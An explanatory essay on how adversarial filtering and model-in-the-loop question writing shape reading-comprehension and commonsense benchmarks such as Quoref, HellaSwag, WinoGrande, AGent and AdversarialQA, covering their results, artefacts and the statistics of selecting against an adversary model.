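These are the first results on the test set. XLNet is a model similar to BERT, pre-trained on about six times as much text. The human score comes from the researchers' own answers to 400 questions.

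| System | Test F1 |
|---|---|
| BERT trained on SQuAD 1.1 (the adversary) | 0, by construction |
| XLNet trained on Quoref, passage only | 28.2 |
| BERT trained on Quoref, passage only | 29.3 |
| QANet trained on Quoref | 38.9 |
| BERT trained on Quoref | 66.4 |
| XLNet trained on Quoref | 70.5 |
| People | 93.4 |

A BERT model with the same design as Quoref's adversary went from 0 to 66.4 F1 after training on Quoref. DROP's adversary, BiDAF, reached only 27.5 F1 after retraining on DROP, partly because it still couldn't return a calculated number. BERT could return the kind of answer Quoref required, except on the 10% of questions with several answer spans. Much of the difficulty that Quoref's adversary selected for was therefore specific to a model trained on SQuAD.

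Dasigi and colleagues suggest that BERT may have improved because it had some ability to resolve coreference that it hadn't used when trained on SQuAD, or because it learned artefacts in Quoref. They found evidence of artefacts. The first or most frequent entity in the paragraph was the answer to 51% of the development questions that BERT answered correctly, compared with 12% of those it missed. For XLNet the figures were 48% and 11%.

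These percentages can be turned around to show how well BERT did on each kind of question. It got 58.4% of the development answers exactly right, so the share of all questions with such a main entity as the answer is

0.584 × 51% + 0.416 × 12% ≈ 35%.

BERT was right on about 86% of these questions and 44% of the rest. The same calculation for XLNet also gives a share of 35%, with 89% of those questions and 52% of the rest answered correctly. A model can therefore do well on Quoref by favouring the main character of a film plot or the subject of an article. Some of this advantage may be legitimate, since "he" in a biography usually refers to its subject, and a model that resolves the pronoun correctly will then return the same name as one that guesses the subject.

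The passage-only models almost always chose the most frequent entity. Dasigi and colleagues took the models' low scores as a sign that most questions need coreference, but this inference is weak because the scores show only that a model usually needs the question to find the answer. The model might still use the question only for word matching, as in the Frankie example.

The 23-point gap between XLNet and people was also partly due to model size. The large version of BERT didn't fit on the researchers' hardware. In *Coreferential Reasoning Learning for Language Representation*, Ye, Lin and colleagues (2020) got 74.0 F1 with large BERT and 82.1 with large RoBERTa, after adding small components for pronouns and for answers with several spans.

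### Shortcuts the adversary hadn't learned

Wu and colleagues argue that an adversary can remove only the shortcuts it has learned. Quoref's adversary was a BERT model trained on SQuAD, so it could catch questions answerable from the word clues it had learned there. It had never seen a Quoref question, so it could not have learned that the answer was often the main character. Any model later trained on the finished dataset could learn that pattern.

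Wu and colleagues add that BERT could fail on a question for reasons unrelated to coreference, either because Quoref has different word clues from SQuAD or because its text is of a different kind. The second reason may be weaker, since, as they note, both datasets come from Wikipedia. But film plots make up a much larger share of Quoref than of SQuAD, and Quoref's paragraphs are much longer.

They ran five tests on Quoref's development questions to look for remaining shortcuts. Three used TASE, then the leading model on Quoref, which labels each word of the passage as part of an answer or not. They trained it on deliberately incomplete data and counted the questions it could still answer. They ran the same tests on 200 questions of their own, described below, and on questions that a program generated from CoNLL-2012, a standard coreference dataset.

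| Shortcut | Quoref | New questions | CoNLL-2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick a random person's name from the passage | 9.4% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Train with only the question word, such as "who" | 23.0% | 13.6% | 13.1% |
| Train without any question | 21.5% | 11.6% | 11.6% |
| Answer lies in the sentence most similar to the question | 28.7% | 24.5% | 21.4% |
| Train on only the most similar sentence | 50.7% | 35.4% | 9.9% |

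A model trained only on single sentences, which could not have learned from that training to link a pronoun to a name in another sentence, answered half of Quoref's questions. It answered under 10% of the CoNLL-2012 questions, and Wu and colleagues conclude that coreference in Quoref is much easier than naturally occurring coreference. The comparison exaggerates the difference, though, because the CoNLL-2012 questions were generated and are noisy, and a garbled question is hard to answer with or without a shortcut.

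The 50.7% and the 78% are compatible. If 22% of the development questions don't need coreference, then at least 29% of all development questions need it and were still answerable by the single-sentence model. Some of these may be like the Frankie question, where the pronoun and the name are in the same sentence. For others, the model may have learned to resolve coreference during pre-training, a possibility Wu and colleagues mention. The 78% estimates how many questions a careful reader could answer only by resolving coreference, so it doesn't show how many of a model's correct answers came from doing so.

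### A student's 200 questions

Wu and colleagues then tried to write better questions without an adversary. They gave a computer science student two rules:

1. The question must connect a referring expression to an earlier, more informative one in a different sentence. A name is more informative than a common noun, and a common noun more than a pronoun.
2. The passage must contain many names, so that there are several candidates, and many pronouns.

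The student wrote 200 questions on passages from Quoref's development set, so a change of subject can't explain any change in scores. One passage mentions that the song "Diamonds" entered the Canadian Hot 100 and later that it "remained atop of it for four consecutive weeks". The student asked for the chart's full name. To answer, a model has to work out that the second "it" refers to the chart and not the song.

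Wu and colleagues give the fall in scores from Quoref to the new questions as 13 to 18 points. For the two models trained only on Quoref's questions, it was 15 and 18:

| Model | Quoref development F1 | New questions F1 |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (large) | 79.6 | 64.4 |
| TASE | 84.1 | 66.5 |

With 200 questions the margin of error is about 6 points, so the fall is too large to be chance. Their results also show how little of it comes from having fewer single-sentence questions. On questions that the single-sentence model could answer, TASE scored 94.8 on Quoref and 89.0 on the new set. On the rest it scored 73.0 and 54.2. If only the proportions had changed, TASE would have scored

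0.354 × 94.8 + 0.646 × 73.0 ≈ 80.7,

a fall of 3.4 points. The other 14 points arose because the new questions were harder within each group, especially those that the single-sentence model couldn't answer.

The second rule may explain this, because it gives a model more names to choose between. But one person also wrote all the new questions, in their own style. One question, "Who did release an EP called Sect In Sgt?", is awkward English. Its answer is John Frusciante, the subject of the passage, so a model that favours the main entity would still get it right. Wu and colleagues checked 50 of the questions and found that a person could answer all of them, but they report no human F1 to compare with Quoref's 93.4.

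Training experiments give better evidence that the student's questions depend on coreference. Wu and colleagues trained TASE on 18,906 questions generated from the CoNLL-2012 coreference data before training it on Quoref. Its score on the student's questions rose from 66.5 to 73.0, but its score on Quoref's development set rose by only one point. Extra training on SQuAD, with over four times as many questions, raised the score on the student's questions to only 68.0. RoBERTa gained about 2 points from the coreference data, which could be chance.

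Ye and colleagues' results are more favourable to Quoref. They continued BERT's pre-training with an added task, in which the model recovered a hidden occurrence of a repeated noun by copying from elsewhere in the text. This raised the smaller BERT's score by 4.4 points on Quoref and by an average of 1.7 on six other question-answering datasets. For the large BERT, the gains were 2.9 and 1.0. Quoref therefore seems to depend on coreference more than ordinary reading tests do, although training on repeated nouns could also strengthen a preference for the most frequent name.

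### Changing who "he" is

Another way to test whether a model follows a chain of references is to change the chain, as Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein (2022) did by hand for 100 Quoref questions in *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow*. In one passage, the composer Górecki mentions that he had an aunt in Auschwitz, and the model must give the last name of the person with the aunt. They rewrote the passage so that Górecki has a nephew named Mike Wazowski, and added that "He" had an aunt in Auschwitz. The correct answer is now Wazowski, but Górecki is still in the passage as a tempting wrong answer.

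The large RoBERTa fell from 92.0 to 70.7 F1 on these questions, and the smaller BERT fell from 82.5 to 39.2. Ray Choudhury and colleagues conclude that the models don't resolve coreference in the expected way. RoBERTa's score of 70.7 suggests that it often followed the change, since always choosing the original main character would have given the old answer.

They also tried a simple rule that finds the sentence most similar to the question and returns a name of the right type from it. The best version scored 21.5 F1 on Quoref, far below the 50.9 of even their smallest BERT model. The models had learned some unknown mixture of shortcuts and reading that worked better than this rule.

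### Later models

There seem to be few published Quoref scores for general-purpose language models. In *Enhancing In-Context Learning with Answer Feedback for Multi-Span Question Answering*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 on 500 development questions. It scored 51.1 F1 with instructions alone and 80.3 with three randomly chosen examples in the prompt. Three examples can hardly have taught it coreference, so most of the increase probably came from learning the expected answer format. The best fine-tuned system they cite scored 86.7, though on different test data.

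Newer models are unlikely to get official Quoref scores. AllenNLP, which distributes Quoref, provides a leaderboard that scores systems on the hidden test set. Ai2, the institute behind AllenNLP, announced that it would archive its leaderboards in mid-May 2025 and accept no new submissions.

More recent models have done well on other coreference tests. In *Correct-Detect* (2025), Llama 3.1 correctly resolved 86.4% of a set of unambiguous references, compared with 76.8% for people. The wording of the prompt mattered here too, because with a standard question format for such tests, Llama often named famous people or literary characters instead of resolving the reference. Porada found that language models that improved on one style of coreference test did not always improve on another, so high scores on these tests may not predict high scores on Quoref.

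## How does filtering finished questions against a model work?

In adversarial filtering, the designers run a model on a finished pool of questions and discard or set aside the ones it answers correctly. Quoref's workers, by contrast, could keep rewriting a question until BERT got it wrong.

The model has to train on the task first, and it might memorise the answers to its training questions, so designers use cross-validation. They split the pool into, say, five parts, train the model on four and test it on the fifth, and repeat this until they have tested every question on a model that didn't train on it.

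### ReCoRD and HotpotQA

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2018) generated the questions in *ReCoRD* from 170,000 CNN and Daily Mail articles. Each passage is the opening of an article plus the editors' bullet-point summary. A program took a later sentence from the article and blanked out a name that also occurs in the passage, and the model has to fill in the blank. For example, one passage describes a lawsuit claiming that Led Zeppelin took "Stairway to Heaven" from the song "Taurus". The later sentence says that parts of "Stairway to Heaven" sound almost identical to parts of another song, whose title is blank. The program skipped sentences that shared three consecutive words with the passage, and still produced 770,000 questions.

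The adversary was SAN, one of the better reading networks before BERT. In five-fold cross-validation, it answered 68% of the questions correctly. Zhang and colleagues discarded those, which left 244,000. They then had one crowdworker answer each remaining question, and the workers' answers matched the reference on only half of them (122,000).

This kind of filter keeps whatever questions the model gets wrong. Some are hard, but others have two equally good answers or a wrong reference answer, and an automatically generated pool has many of these flawed questions. The human check therefore mattered as much as the machine one. Zhang and colleagues kept only questions that a worker had answered correctly, and for the development and test sets they required correct answers from two workers.

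After training on the finished dataset, SAN scored 40.7 F1 on the test set, close to DocQA (39.8) and QANet (37.8). DocQA with ELMo reached 46.7. Zhang and colleagues take the similar scores as a sign that the questions were hard for other models too. People scored 91.7, but that figure overstates human performance because two people had already answered every test question correctly.

Zhang and colleagues sampled 100 development questions and judged that 75% needed common sense and only 3% could be answered by matching a paraphrase. They credit the filter for the low share of paraphrase questions, but do not report the same breakdown for the questions it discarded.

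HotpotQA does allow such a comparison. Its questions are meant to be multi-hop, meaning that answering one requires combining facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) first set aside 18,089 questions, mostly from workers whose questions tended to need only one paragraph. They ran three-fold cross-validation on the rest, and their model answered 60% of them correctly and with high confidence. They kept these 56,814 questions in the training set rather than discarding them, and drew the development and test sets only from the harder remainder.

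The easier questions were useful there. Removing them from the training data lowered the model's development F1 from 55.1 to 43.6.

The filter barely changed the share of questions that need two paragraphs, which was 93.3% among the easier questions and 92.0% in the development set. It had a larger effect on questions that ask for something with several properties, such as the former Pittsburgh Pirate nicknamed "The Cobra". These made up 32% of the easier questions and 15% of the development set. A model may be able to answer many of them from one property, just as the nickname alone identifies this player.

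### SWAG's machine-written endings

With multiple-choice questions, designers can keep the question and replace the wrong options. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) did this with video captions. The model reads one caption and the start of the next, then chooses among four endings. In one example, a woman takes a seat at a piano. The right ending is that she nervously sets her fingers on the keys, and one wrong ending is that she sits on a bench while her sister plays with a doll.

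The right ending is usually the real caption. For the wrong ones, a language model wrote 1,023 different endings per question, and the filter chose among them:

1. Start with nine of the machine-written endings for each question.
2. Split the questions at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing, and train a classifier to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
3. For each test question, find the endings that the classifier correctly rated below the real one. Swap up to two of them for unused endings that it rates higher.
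4. Repeat with a new random split until the classifier's accuracy stops falling.

The classifier combined four small networks. Three used only the second caption, and the fourth used text lengths and the language model's word probabilities. Zellers and colleagues deliberately chose such limited networks because style alone shouldn't reveal what happens next in a video. Anything these networks could predict was therefore an artefact almost by definition. Filtering reduced their accuracy from about 60% to near chance, and crowdworkers then removed machine-written endings that were gibberish or better than the real one.

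People scored 88% on the 113,000 finished questions, and the best model scored under 60%. Then BERT arrived and reached over 86%.

In a follow-up paper, *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) looked for the reason. Their BERT scored 86.7% with the full question and 74.8% with only the four endings, where guessing would give 25%. When they also shuffled the words within each ending, it still scored 60.4%. BERT had detected differences between human and machine writing that the four small networks had missed.

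Filtering with a stronger classifier would not have been enough to make SWAG hard for BERT. HellaSwag reran the filter with BERT as the adversary on endings from SWAG's language model, and BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75% because too few of the endings were convincing. With endings from GPT, a better language model, its accuracy fell below 30%.

### HellaSwag

HellaSwag therefore used GPT to write the endings and BERT to filter them. It also added how-to articles from WikiHow, with endings two sentences long. Longer endings gave GPT more chances to write something a person would find absurd, but also gave BERT more clues. BERT's accuracy after filtering settled at about 35% with one-sentence endings, 40% with two and 50% with three.

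On the video captions, filtering at first reduced BERT's accuracy to 25.5%, but people scored only 60% because many of the remaining "wrong" endings were reasonable. Crowdworkers rated the endings over several rounds, and Zellers and colleagues replaced the realistic ones until people scored 94%. BERT's accuracy also rose, and it scored 51.7% on this part of the final test. As with ReCoRD, bad questions accounted for some of the difficulty that the filter had added.

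On the full HellaSwag test set, people scored 95.6% and BERT scored 47.3%. BERT was still the best of the models, even though the answer options had been chosen to fool it. A BERT trained on SWAG scored 34.6% on HellaSwag. This fits the idea that it had mostly learned SWAG's quirks, but the choice of options could also explain the low score. Zellers and colleagues concluded that designers should rebuild such benchmarks with each new generation of models.

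### AFLite

SWAG's method needs a program that writes spare options, and with BERT as the adversary it also needs a large network retrained in every round. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, introduced a cheaper algorithm, AFLite, that only removes items from an existing dataset. It works on any task with a fixed set of labels, such as yes/no or multiple choice:

1. Fine-tune a large model on a small part of the data, and don't use that part again.
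2. Run the model once on every remaining item and save its internal representation, a list of numbers that summarises the item. These numbers stay fixed from then on.
3. Split the items at random into a training part and a held-out part. Train a simple linear classifier to predict the labels from the saved numbers, and record its predictions on the held-out part. Do this many times with new splits.
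4. Give each item a predictability score, which is the share of its held-out predictions that are right.
5. Remove the items with the highest scores, up to a maximum number per round, but only if they score at or above a threshold.
6. Return to step 3 with the remaining items. Stop when a round removes fewer than the maximum, or when the dataset has shrunk to a minimum size.

For WinoGrande, Sakaguchi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on 5,000 items. In each round, they trained 64 classifiers on 10,000 items each and removed at most 500 items, using a threshold of 0.75. Filtering reduced the dataset from about 47,000 items to 12,282, which must have taken more than 60 rounds.

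Suppose one round of filtering starts with five yes/no questions about a shipwreck, and their writers tended to use "only" when the answer was no. There are ten ways to hold out two of the five questions, so ten classifiers each train on three questions and predict the answers to the other two. Each question gets four predictions.

| Item | Question | Answer | Right predictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
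| A | Did only the captain survive? | No | 4 of 4 | 1.00 |
| B | Was the ship called the *Halcyon*? | Yes | 4 of 4 | 1.00 |
| C | Was grain the only cargo? | No | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| D | Did the ship sail before the storm? | Yes | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |
| E | Was the mate the only man ashore? | Yes | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |

With a threshold of 0.75 and a maximum of two removals per round, the filter removes A and B. C also reaches the threshold, but it stays for now because the round has already reached its maximum. In a full-sized dataset, the next round would score C again. With A and others like it gone, the classifiers would have fewer examples linking "only" to "no", so C's score might drop below the threshold and C might stay for good. Rescoring after every small cut keeps the filter from removing more items than necessary.

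The average of the five scores, 0.70, is the classifiers' accuracy on held-out items. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) defines a dataset's bias as this accuracy. The goal is to find the subset with the lowest bias above a minimum size. There are far too many subsets to check them all, so AFLite approximates the search by repeatedly removing the items with the highest scores. In the example, the three remaining items average 0.50, which is chance for a yes/no question.

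### Predictable items and flawed items

AFLite relies on the assumption that if a simple classifier can reliably predict an item's label, an artefact reveals that label. This is true of item A, but it would be false of item B if the passage began by naming the ship. B would then be predictable only because it is easy. RoBERTa's representation may already encode the agreement between question and passage, and a linear classifier can use that as readily as it uses the word "only". SWAG's small networks were too weak to have this problem, but they also missed most of the clues that BERT later detected.

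Low scores are also ambiguous. E might survive the filter because it breaks the "only" pattern, so a model has to use the passage to answer it, but it would score just as low if its recorded answer were wrong.

Le Bras and colleagues tested the assumption on artificial data, where they knew which clues were artefacts. The data were points in two classes arranged in rings, which a linear classifier can't separate. They then gave 75% of the points extra features that revealed the class. On the dataset with the widest gap between the rings, filtering cut a linear classifier's accuracy from 83.5% to 50.7%. The accuracy of a classifier that can learn curved boundaries fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%. AFLite can therefore remove an artefact and leave the real task mostly intact, at least when a linear classifier can detect the artefact but can't solve the task, which isn't guaranteed in text.

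They also filtered SNLI, a set of sentence pairs with the same three labels as MNLI (follows, contradicts or neither). AFLite kept about a sixth of the 550,000 training pairs. For comparison, they also trained on a random sixth:

| Accuracy | All of SNLI | Random sixth | AFLite's sixth |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa, second sentence only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
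| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |

Having less training data explains only about 4 of the 30 points that RoBERTa lost. The fall in the middle row shows that AFLite did remove artefacts, because nobody can judge whether one sentence follows from another without seeing both. But people's scores fell too, by 10 points, and people don't rely on SNLI's statistical quirks. Le Bras and colleagues accept that the filter may have removed some genuinely easy items.

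AFLite can remove a clear item and keep one whose label is doubtful. It removed a pair in which the first sentence describes a man in a green apron smiling behind a food stand and the second is "A man smiles." It kept a pair in which the first sentence describes an older gentleman speaking at a podium and the second says a man is giving a speech. That pair is labelled "neither", and many readers would disagree. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Phang, Chen and colleagues found that AFLite favours items on which annotators disagree and makes model rankings unstable.

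There is some evidence that models trained on filtered data rely less on shortcuts. A RoBERTa trained on 182,000 filtered SNLI pairs did better than one trained on all 550,000 on HANS, a test designed to catch models that rely on shared words. It scored 46.3% against 28.2% on one part of HANS, and 38.5% against 21.7% on another. On most of the other tests the two models were about equal. Part of the gain on HANS may come from a habit of answering "neither" and not from better understanding, because the filtered data contain many more "neither" pairs than contradictions, and Le Bras and colleagues scored only the HANS items where the second sentence does not follow.

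Of the filtered datasets, QNLI is the closest to reading comprehension. It is a version of SQuAD in which a model judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Filtering lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on QNLI from over 90% to 77.7%.

WinoGrande is a set of short sentences, each with a blank to fill. The items began as pairs of nearly identical sentences with opposite answers. In one pair, Robert gets up at nine and Samuel at six. The model must say who had less time to get ready for school in one sentence, and who had more in the other. Sakaguchi and colleagues show a pair that AFLite removed, in which a monkey loves some balls and ignores some blocks because it finds them exciting in one sentence and dull in the other. They call the link between "loved" and "exciting" a bias of the dataset, but it could equally count as common sense, since a person would use the same link to answer.

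The pairs guarded against answering by word association, since an association that gives the right answer for one twin tends to give the wrong answer for the other. AFLite often removed only one twin. Sakaguchi and colleagues report that about a third of the remaining items have no twin, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) puts the figure at slightly more than half.

At release, the best model scored 79.1% on WinoGrande and people scored 94.0%. A later system, UNICORN, reached 91.2%, and *WinoWhat* (2025) lists 87.5% for GPT-4 with a few examples in the prompt.

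### AGent's unanswerable questions

Filtering can also produce unanswerable questions. Tran, Do and colleagues (2023), in *AGent*, started with much the same TF-IDF pairing that had given Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang such easy questions, and added an adversary. (Tran also led the study, described earlier, of how models trained on SQuAD 2.0 respond to misleading sentences.) Their method has three steps:

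1. Pair each SQuAD 1.1 question with the ten most similar paragraphs other than its own, using TF-IDF. This gave 975,520 candidates.
2. Train six models, the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT, on answerable questions and a random sample of the candidates. Drop that sample, and keep any other candidate that at least two of the six models try to answer. This left 89,432, or about one in ten.
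3. Remove candidates that the new paragraph may really answer. This left 50,404.

One of the resulting questions asks for the atomic number of oxygen. Its new paragraph gives Dalton's value for oxygen's atomic mass, 8 times that of hydrogen, and the modern value, about 16. Both numbers are plausible answers. Oxygen's atomic number is 8, but the paragraph doesn't give the atomic number.

The third step deals with the problem that ReCoRD's designers solved with crowdworkers. If several models answer a supposedly unanswerable question, they may be right. Let *n*ₐ be the number of models that answer and *c*ₐ the sum of their confidence scores, and let *n*ᵤ and *c*ᵤ be the same for the models that abstain. For SQuAD, each question gets the value

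*V* = *c*ₐ × 0.64^*n*ₐ − *c*ᵤ × 0.69^*n*ᵤ.

If two models answer with a total confidence of 1.7 and four abstain with a total of 3.2, *V* is about −0.03. If all six answer with a total of 5.4, *V* is about 0.37, a stronger sign that the question may be answerable. Tran and colleagues labelled 200 candidates by hand, found the lowest *V* among the answerable ones, and discarded every candidate with a higher *V*. This also removes some of the unanswerable questions that fooled the models most.

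To check for errors, three experts each judged 100 of the finished questions, mixed with 20 answerable ones. After comparing reasons, they found that 6% of the finished questions were answerable after all. The rate was 5% for a second set, made from HotpotQA, and 7% for SQuAD 2.0. The samples are too small to distinguish the three rates.

Tran and colleagues then trained the same six model designs on each kind of data. The table gives their average F1:

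| Training data | SQuAD 2.0, unanswerable | AGent (SQuAD) | Natural Questions, unanswerable | Natural Questions, answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 79.2 | 49.4 | 60.6 | 44.3 |
| AGent (SQuAD) | 29.6 | 81.4 | 78.7 | 41.1 |
| AGent (HotpotQA) | 46.1 | 87.6 | 84.2 | 24.1 |

Models trained on SQuAD 2.0 abstained on only half of AGent's SQuAD questions. This somewhat overstates the questions' difficulty, because they had been filtered against the same six model designs. Models trained on AGent's SQuAD questions did worse in the reverse test, abstaining on less than 30% of SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions, even though both sets use SQuAD paragraphs. Models seem to learn a different way of recognising a missing answer from each set. SQuAD 2.0's workers changed a few words of a question so that it conflicted with the text, whereas AGent keeps the question and changes the paragraph.

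When Tran and colleagues misspelled up to four words in each answerable SQuAD question, the score of a RoBERTa model trained on AGent fell from 88.6 to 34.5, while the score of one trained on SQuAD 2.0 fell from 86.1 to 56.8. Perhaps the model trained on AGent had learned to abstain when important words from the question were missing from the paragraph, which is always the case for misspelled words.

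### SEAL-0 and Humanity's Last Exam

Recent benchmarks apply the same idea to much stronger models, but most don't test reading of a given passage. *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark whose core set, SEAL-0, has 111 factual questions for models that can search the web. The questions were chosen because searching for the answers returns conflicting or unhelpful pages. Six researchers worked on the whole benchmark for eight months, and each question took over an hour on average.

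Each SEAL-0 question was revised until several models failed on it repeatedly, so the method combines a model in the loop with a final filter. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, the mini versions of both, and Llama 4 Scout, with and without web access. A question entered SEAL-0 only if all of them failed across 10 to 15 attempts. Repetition matters because these models can give a different answer each time. If a model has a 30% chance of getting a question right, and the attempts are independent, it will fail 10 times in a row less than 3% of the time. But if its chance is 10%, it will fail 10 times in a row about 35% of the time, and 15 times in a row about 21% of the time, so some questions that a model can occasionally answer will still get through.

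The adversaries scored 0% on SEAL-0 by construction. Of the other models Pham and colleagues tested before release, o3 scored highest, at 14.4% on its high reasoning setting. GPT-5, which they tested after release, scored 43.2% with search and 15.3% without. By then the questions were public, so a model with web access might have found the dataset itself.

People struggle with these questions too. Five researchers who hadn't written the questions answered 50 from SEAL-Hard, a larger set that includes SEAL-0. With unlimited searching, they averaged 38.8%, and the best got 64.0%. So unlike a failure on HellaSwag, where people scored 95.6%, a model's failure on SEAL-0 doesn't mean that it lacks something most people have.

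Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions, filtered questions when experts submitted them. A question went on to human reviewers only if several leading models had failed it. The models its designers tested at release in January 2025 all scored below 10%. The questions come without a text that contains the answer, so it isn't a passage-reading test.

One set in SealQA, LongSeal, is closer to reading comprehension. It gives the model one useful document among many similar ones. When the useful document came first, GPT-4.1 mini answered 32.7% of the questions correctly with 12 distracting documents and 29.5% with 30. Even with only the useful documents, GPT-4.1 answered 48.0% correctly and o3-mini 56.7%.

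## What happens when the adversary is retrained, replaced or removed?

GPT-5 answered many of the SEAL-0 questions that the adversaries had failed, but it differs from them in too many ways for us to tell why the questions were easier for it. Other researchers have changed one thing at a time, by retraining the same adversary with a new random seed, replacing it with a stronger model, or having people write questions without an adversary.

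### One protocol, three adversaries

For *Beat the AI*, Bartolo and colleagues ran the same question-writing task on SQuAD passages three times, with BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa each serving as the adversary in one run. All three models were trained on SQuAD 1.1. Workers had to keep trying until the model's answer scored 40 F1 or less against their own. Each task paid $2 for up to five questions that beat the model. Each run produced 10,000 training, 1,000 development and 1,000 test questions, and the combined set of 36,000 is known as AdversarialQA.

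Three other people then tried to answer each development and test question. If none of them gave the writer's answer, Bartolo and colleagues discarded the question. They measured human performance on the remaining questions by scoring one of the three answers, chosen at random, against the writer's.

| Adversary | Attempts that beat it | Average time per task | Questions someone else could answer | Human F1, test set |
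|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 59.4% | 9.2 minutes | 88.0% | 78.5 |
| BERT | 47.1% | 12.0 minutes | 85.4% | 76.9 |
| RoBERTa | 44.0% | 11.4 minutes | 82.6% | 73.7 |

These human scores are well below the human F1 of 91.2 on SQuAD's leaderboard, partly because each question here has only one reference answer. When Bartolo and colleagues scored RoBERTa on SQuAD with a single reference answer per question, it got about 86 F1 instead of 93.6.

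The human score fell by 4.8 points between the BiDAF set and the RoBERTa set. The questions may have become harder, or more of them may have been ambiguous. Either would explain why other people could answer a smaller share of them. Model scores fell much further. BERT was not the adversary for either set, but after training on SQuAD it scored 60.5 F1 on the BiDAF questions and 28.9 on the RoBERTa questions. If flawed questions lowered human and model scores equally, they would explain only a small part of that 32-point fall.

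The questions also differ in kind from SQuAD's. Bartolo and colleagues read 100 from each set and found that the passage stated the answer almost word for word for 57% of the SQuAD questions, but for only 8% of those written against BiDAF. The adversarial questions used more paraphrase and more often required outside knowledge or combining several facts. Those two requirements became more common as the adversary got stronger. Workers asked fewer "when" questions, and fewer answers were dates, names or numbers, which these models were good at finding.

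### The same model with a new random seed

Fine-tuning involves some chance, because the training program sets the new parameters to random values and shuffles the order of the examples. Two copies of BERT trained on the same questions therefore make slightly different mistakes. Bartolo and colleagues retrained each adversary ten times on SQuAD, changing only the random seed, and tested the copies on the questions that the original had failed:

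| Model | Original, EM | New copies, average EM | Original, F1 | New copies, average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 0.0 | 11.6 | 5.5 | 21.3 |
| BERT | 0.0 | 18.9 | 5.3 | 29.4 |
| RoBERTa | 0.0 | 16.1 | 5.9 | 26.7 |

The originals' F1 is above zero because an answer with a little overlap still counted as a failure.

The new copies of BERT were no better than the original, yet their exact match rose from 0 to about 19. The reason is that the test contains some questions that the original got wrong by bad luck. Let *p* be the probability that a copy trained with a random seed answers a given question correctly. The adversary is one such copy, so the question enters the test with probability 1 − *p*. A new copy then answers it correctly with probability *p*. The probability that the question both enters the test and gets a correct answer from the new copy is *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging over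 all the questions that writers tried, and dividing by the share that entered, gives

expected accuracy = E[*p*(1 − *p*)] / E[1 − *p*],

where E stands for the average over questions.

Suppose that half of the attempted questions are easy for this kind of model, 30% are uncertain and 20% are hard:

| Share of attempts | *p* | Enter the test: share × (1 − *p*) | Enter, and the new copy is right: share × *p*(1 − *p*) |
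|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.025 | 0.02375 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 0.120 | 0.072 |
| 20% | 0.1 | 0.180 | 0.018 |
| Total | | 0.325 | 0.11375 |

The new copy's expected accuracy is 0.11375 / 0.325, or 35%. On the full pool of attempts, the expected accuracy of both copies is 67.5%. The adversary's score falls by 67.5 points, to zero, but the questions are only 32.5 points harder for models of its kind. The other 35 points come from testing the adversary on its own mistakes.

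The new copies' score depends on how much *p* varies between questions. If every copy always made the same mistakes, every *p* would be 0 or 1, and the new copies would also score 0. If every question had the same *p*, selection would depend only on luck, and the new copies would do as well on the test as on the full pool. Of the attempts to beat the original BERT, 52.9% failed, so with pure luck its copies would have scored around 53%. They scored 18.9 EM and 29.4 F1. The comparison is rough because neither measure is the same as the 40 F1 rule, but the copies seem to share most of BERT's failures.

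The formula fits a filter on finished questions better than a model in the loop, because it assumes that the adversary is as likely as any other copy to answer a given question correctly. A writer who sees the adversary's answers may notice a quirk of that copy and write more questions that exploit it. New copies would then do better than the formula predicts.

Bartolo and colleagues suggest using several adversaries at once to depend less on any single copy. If a question must defeat three independent copies, it enters the test with probability (1 − *p*)³, and a fourth copy's expected accuracy is E[*p*(1 − *p*)³] / E[(1 − *p*)³]. In the example, this is about 16%, compared with 35% when a question must defeat only one copy. However, only 16.5% of attempts would get through instead of 32.5%, so writers would need about twice as many. Using three copies of BERT reduces the effect of chance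 differences between copies, but the test would still depend on the choice of model because all three share BERT's weaknesses.

### A stronger model and different training

Replacing the adversary with a stronger model makes a larger difference. RoBERTa trained on SQuAD alone scored 64.3 F1 on the questions written against BiDAF, while retrained copies of BiDAF averaged 21.3. Adding all three adversarial training sets raised RoBERTa's score to 74.1, 4.4 points below the human score of 78.5. The same RoBERTa model scored 65.1 on the questions written against BERT, where people scored 76.9, and 52.7 on those written against RoBERTa, where people scored 73.7. A test built against a weak adversary can therefore become nearly useless for separating models from people once a better model is available.

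The training questions last longer than the test questions. Bartolo and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 10,000 questions from each source in turn, with SQuAD questions from the same passages for comparison. They also tested it on the parts of DROP and Natural Questions that have a single answer span, as SQuAD does. All scores are F1:

| Trained on | SQuAD | BiDAF set | BERT set | RoBERTa set | DROP | Natural Questions |
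|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 39.4 | 62.8 |
| BiDAF set | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 | 55.4 | 66.9 |
| BERT set | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 | 52.6 | 63.6 |
| RoBERTa set | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 | 51.2 | 61.6 |

Training RoBERTa on questions that had fooled BiDAF, a weaker model, raised its score on the questions collected against RoBERTa itself from 22.1 to 39.9. Training it on questions that had fooled RoBERTa raised the score only slightly more, to 41.0. Even with the weaker adversary, people had written the kinds of question that helped RoBERTa improve.

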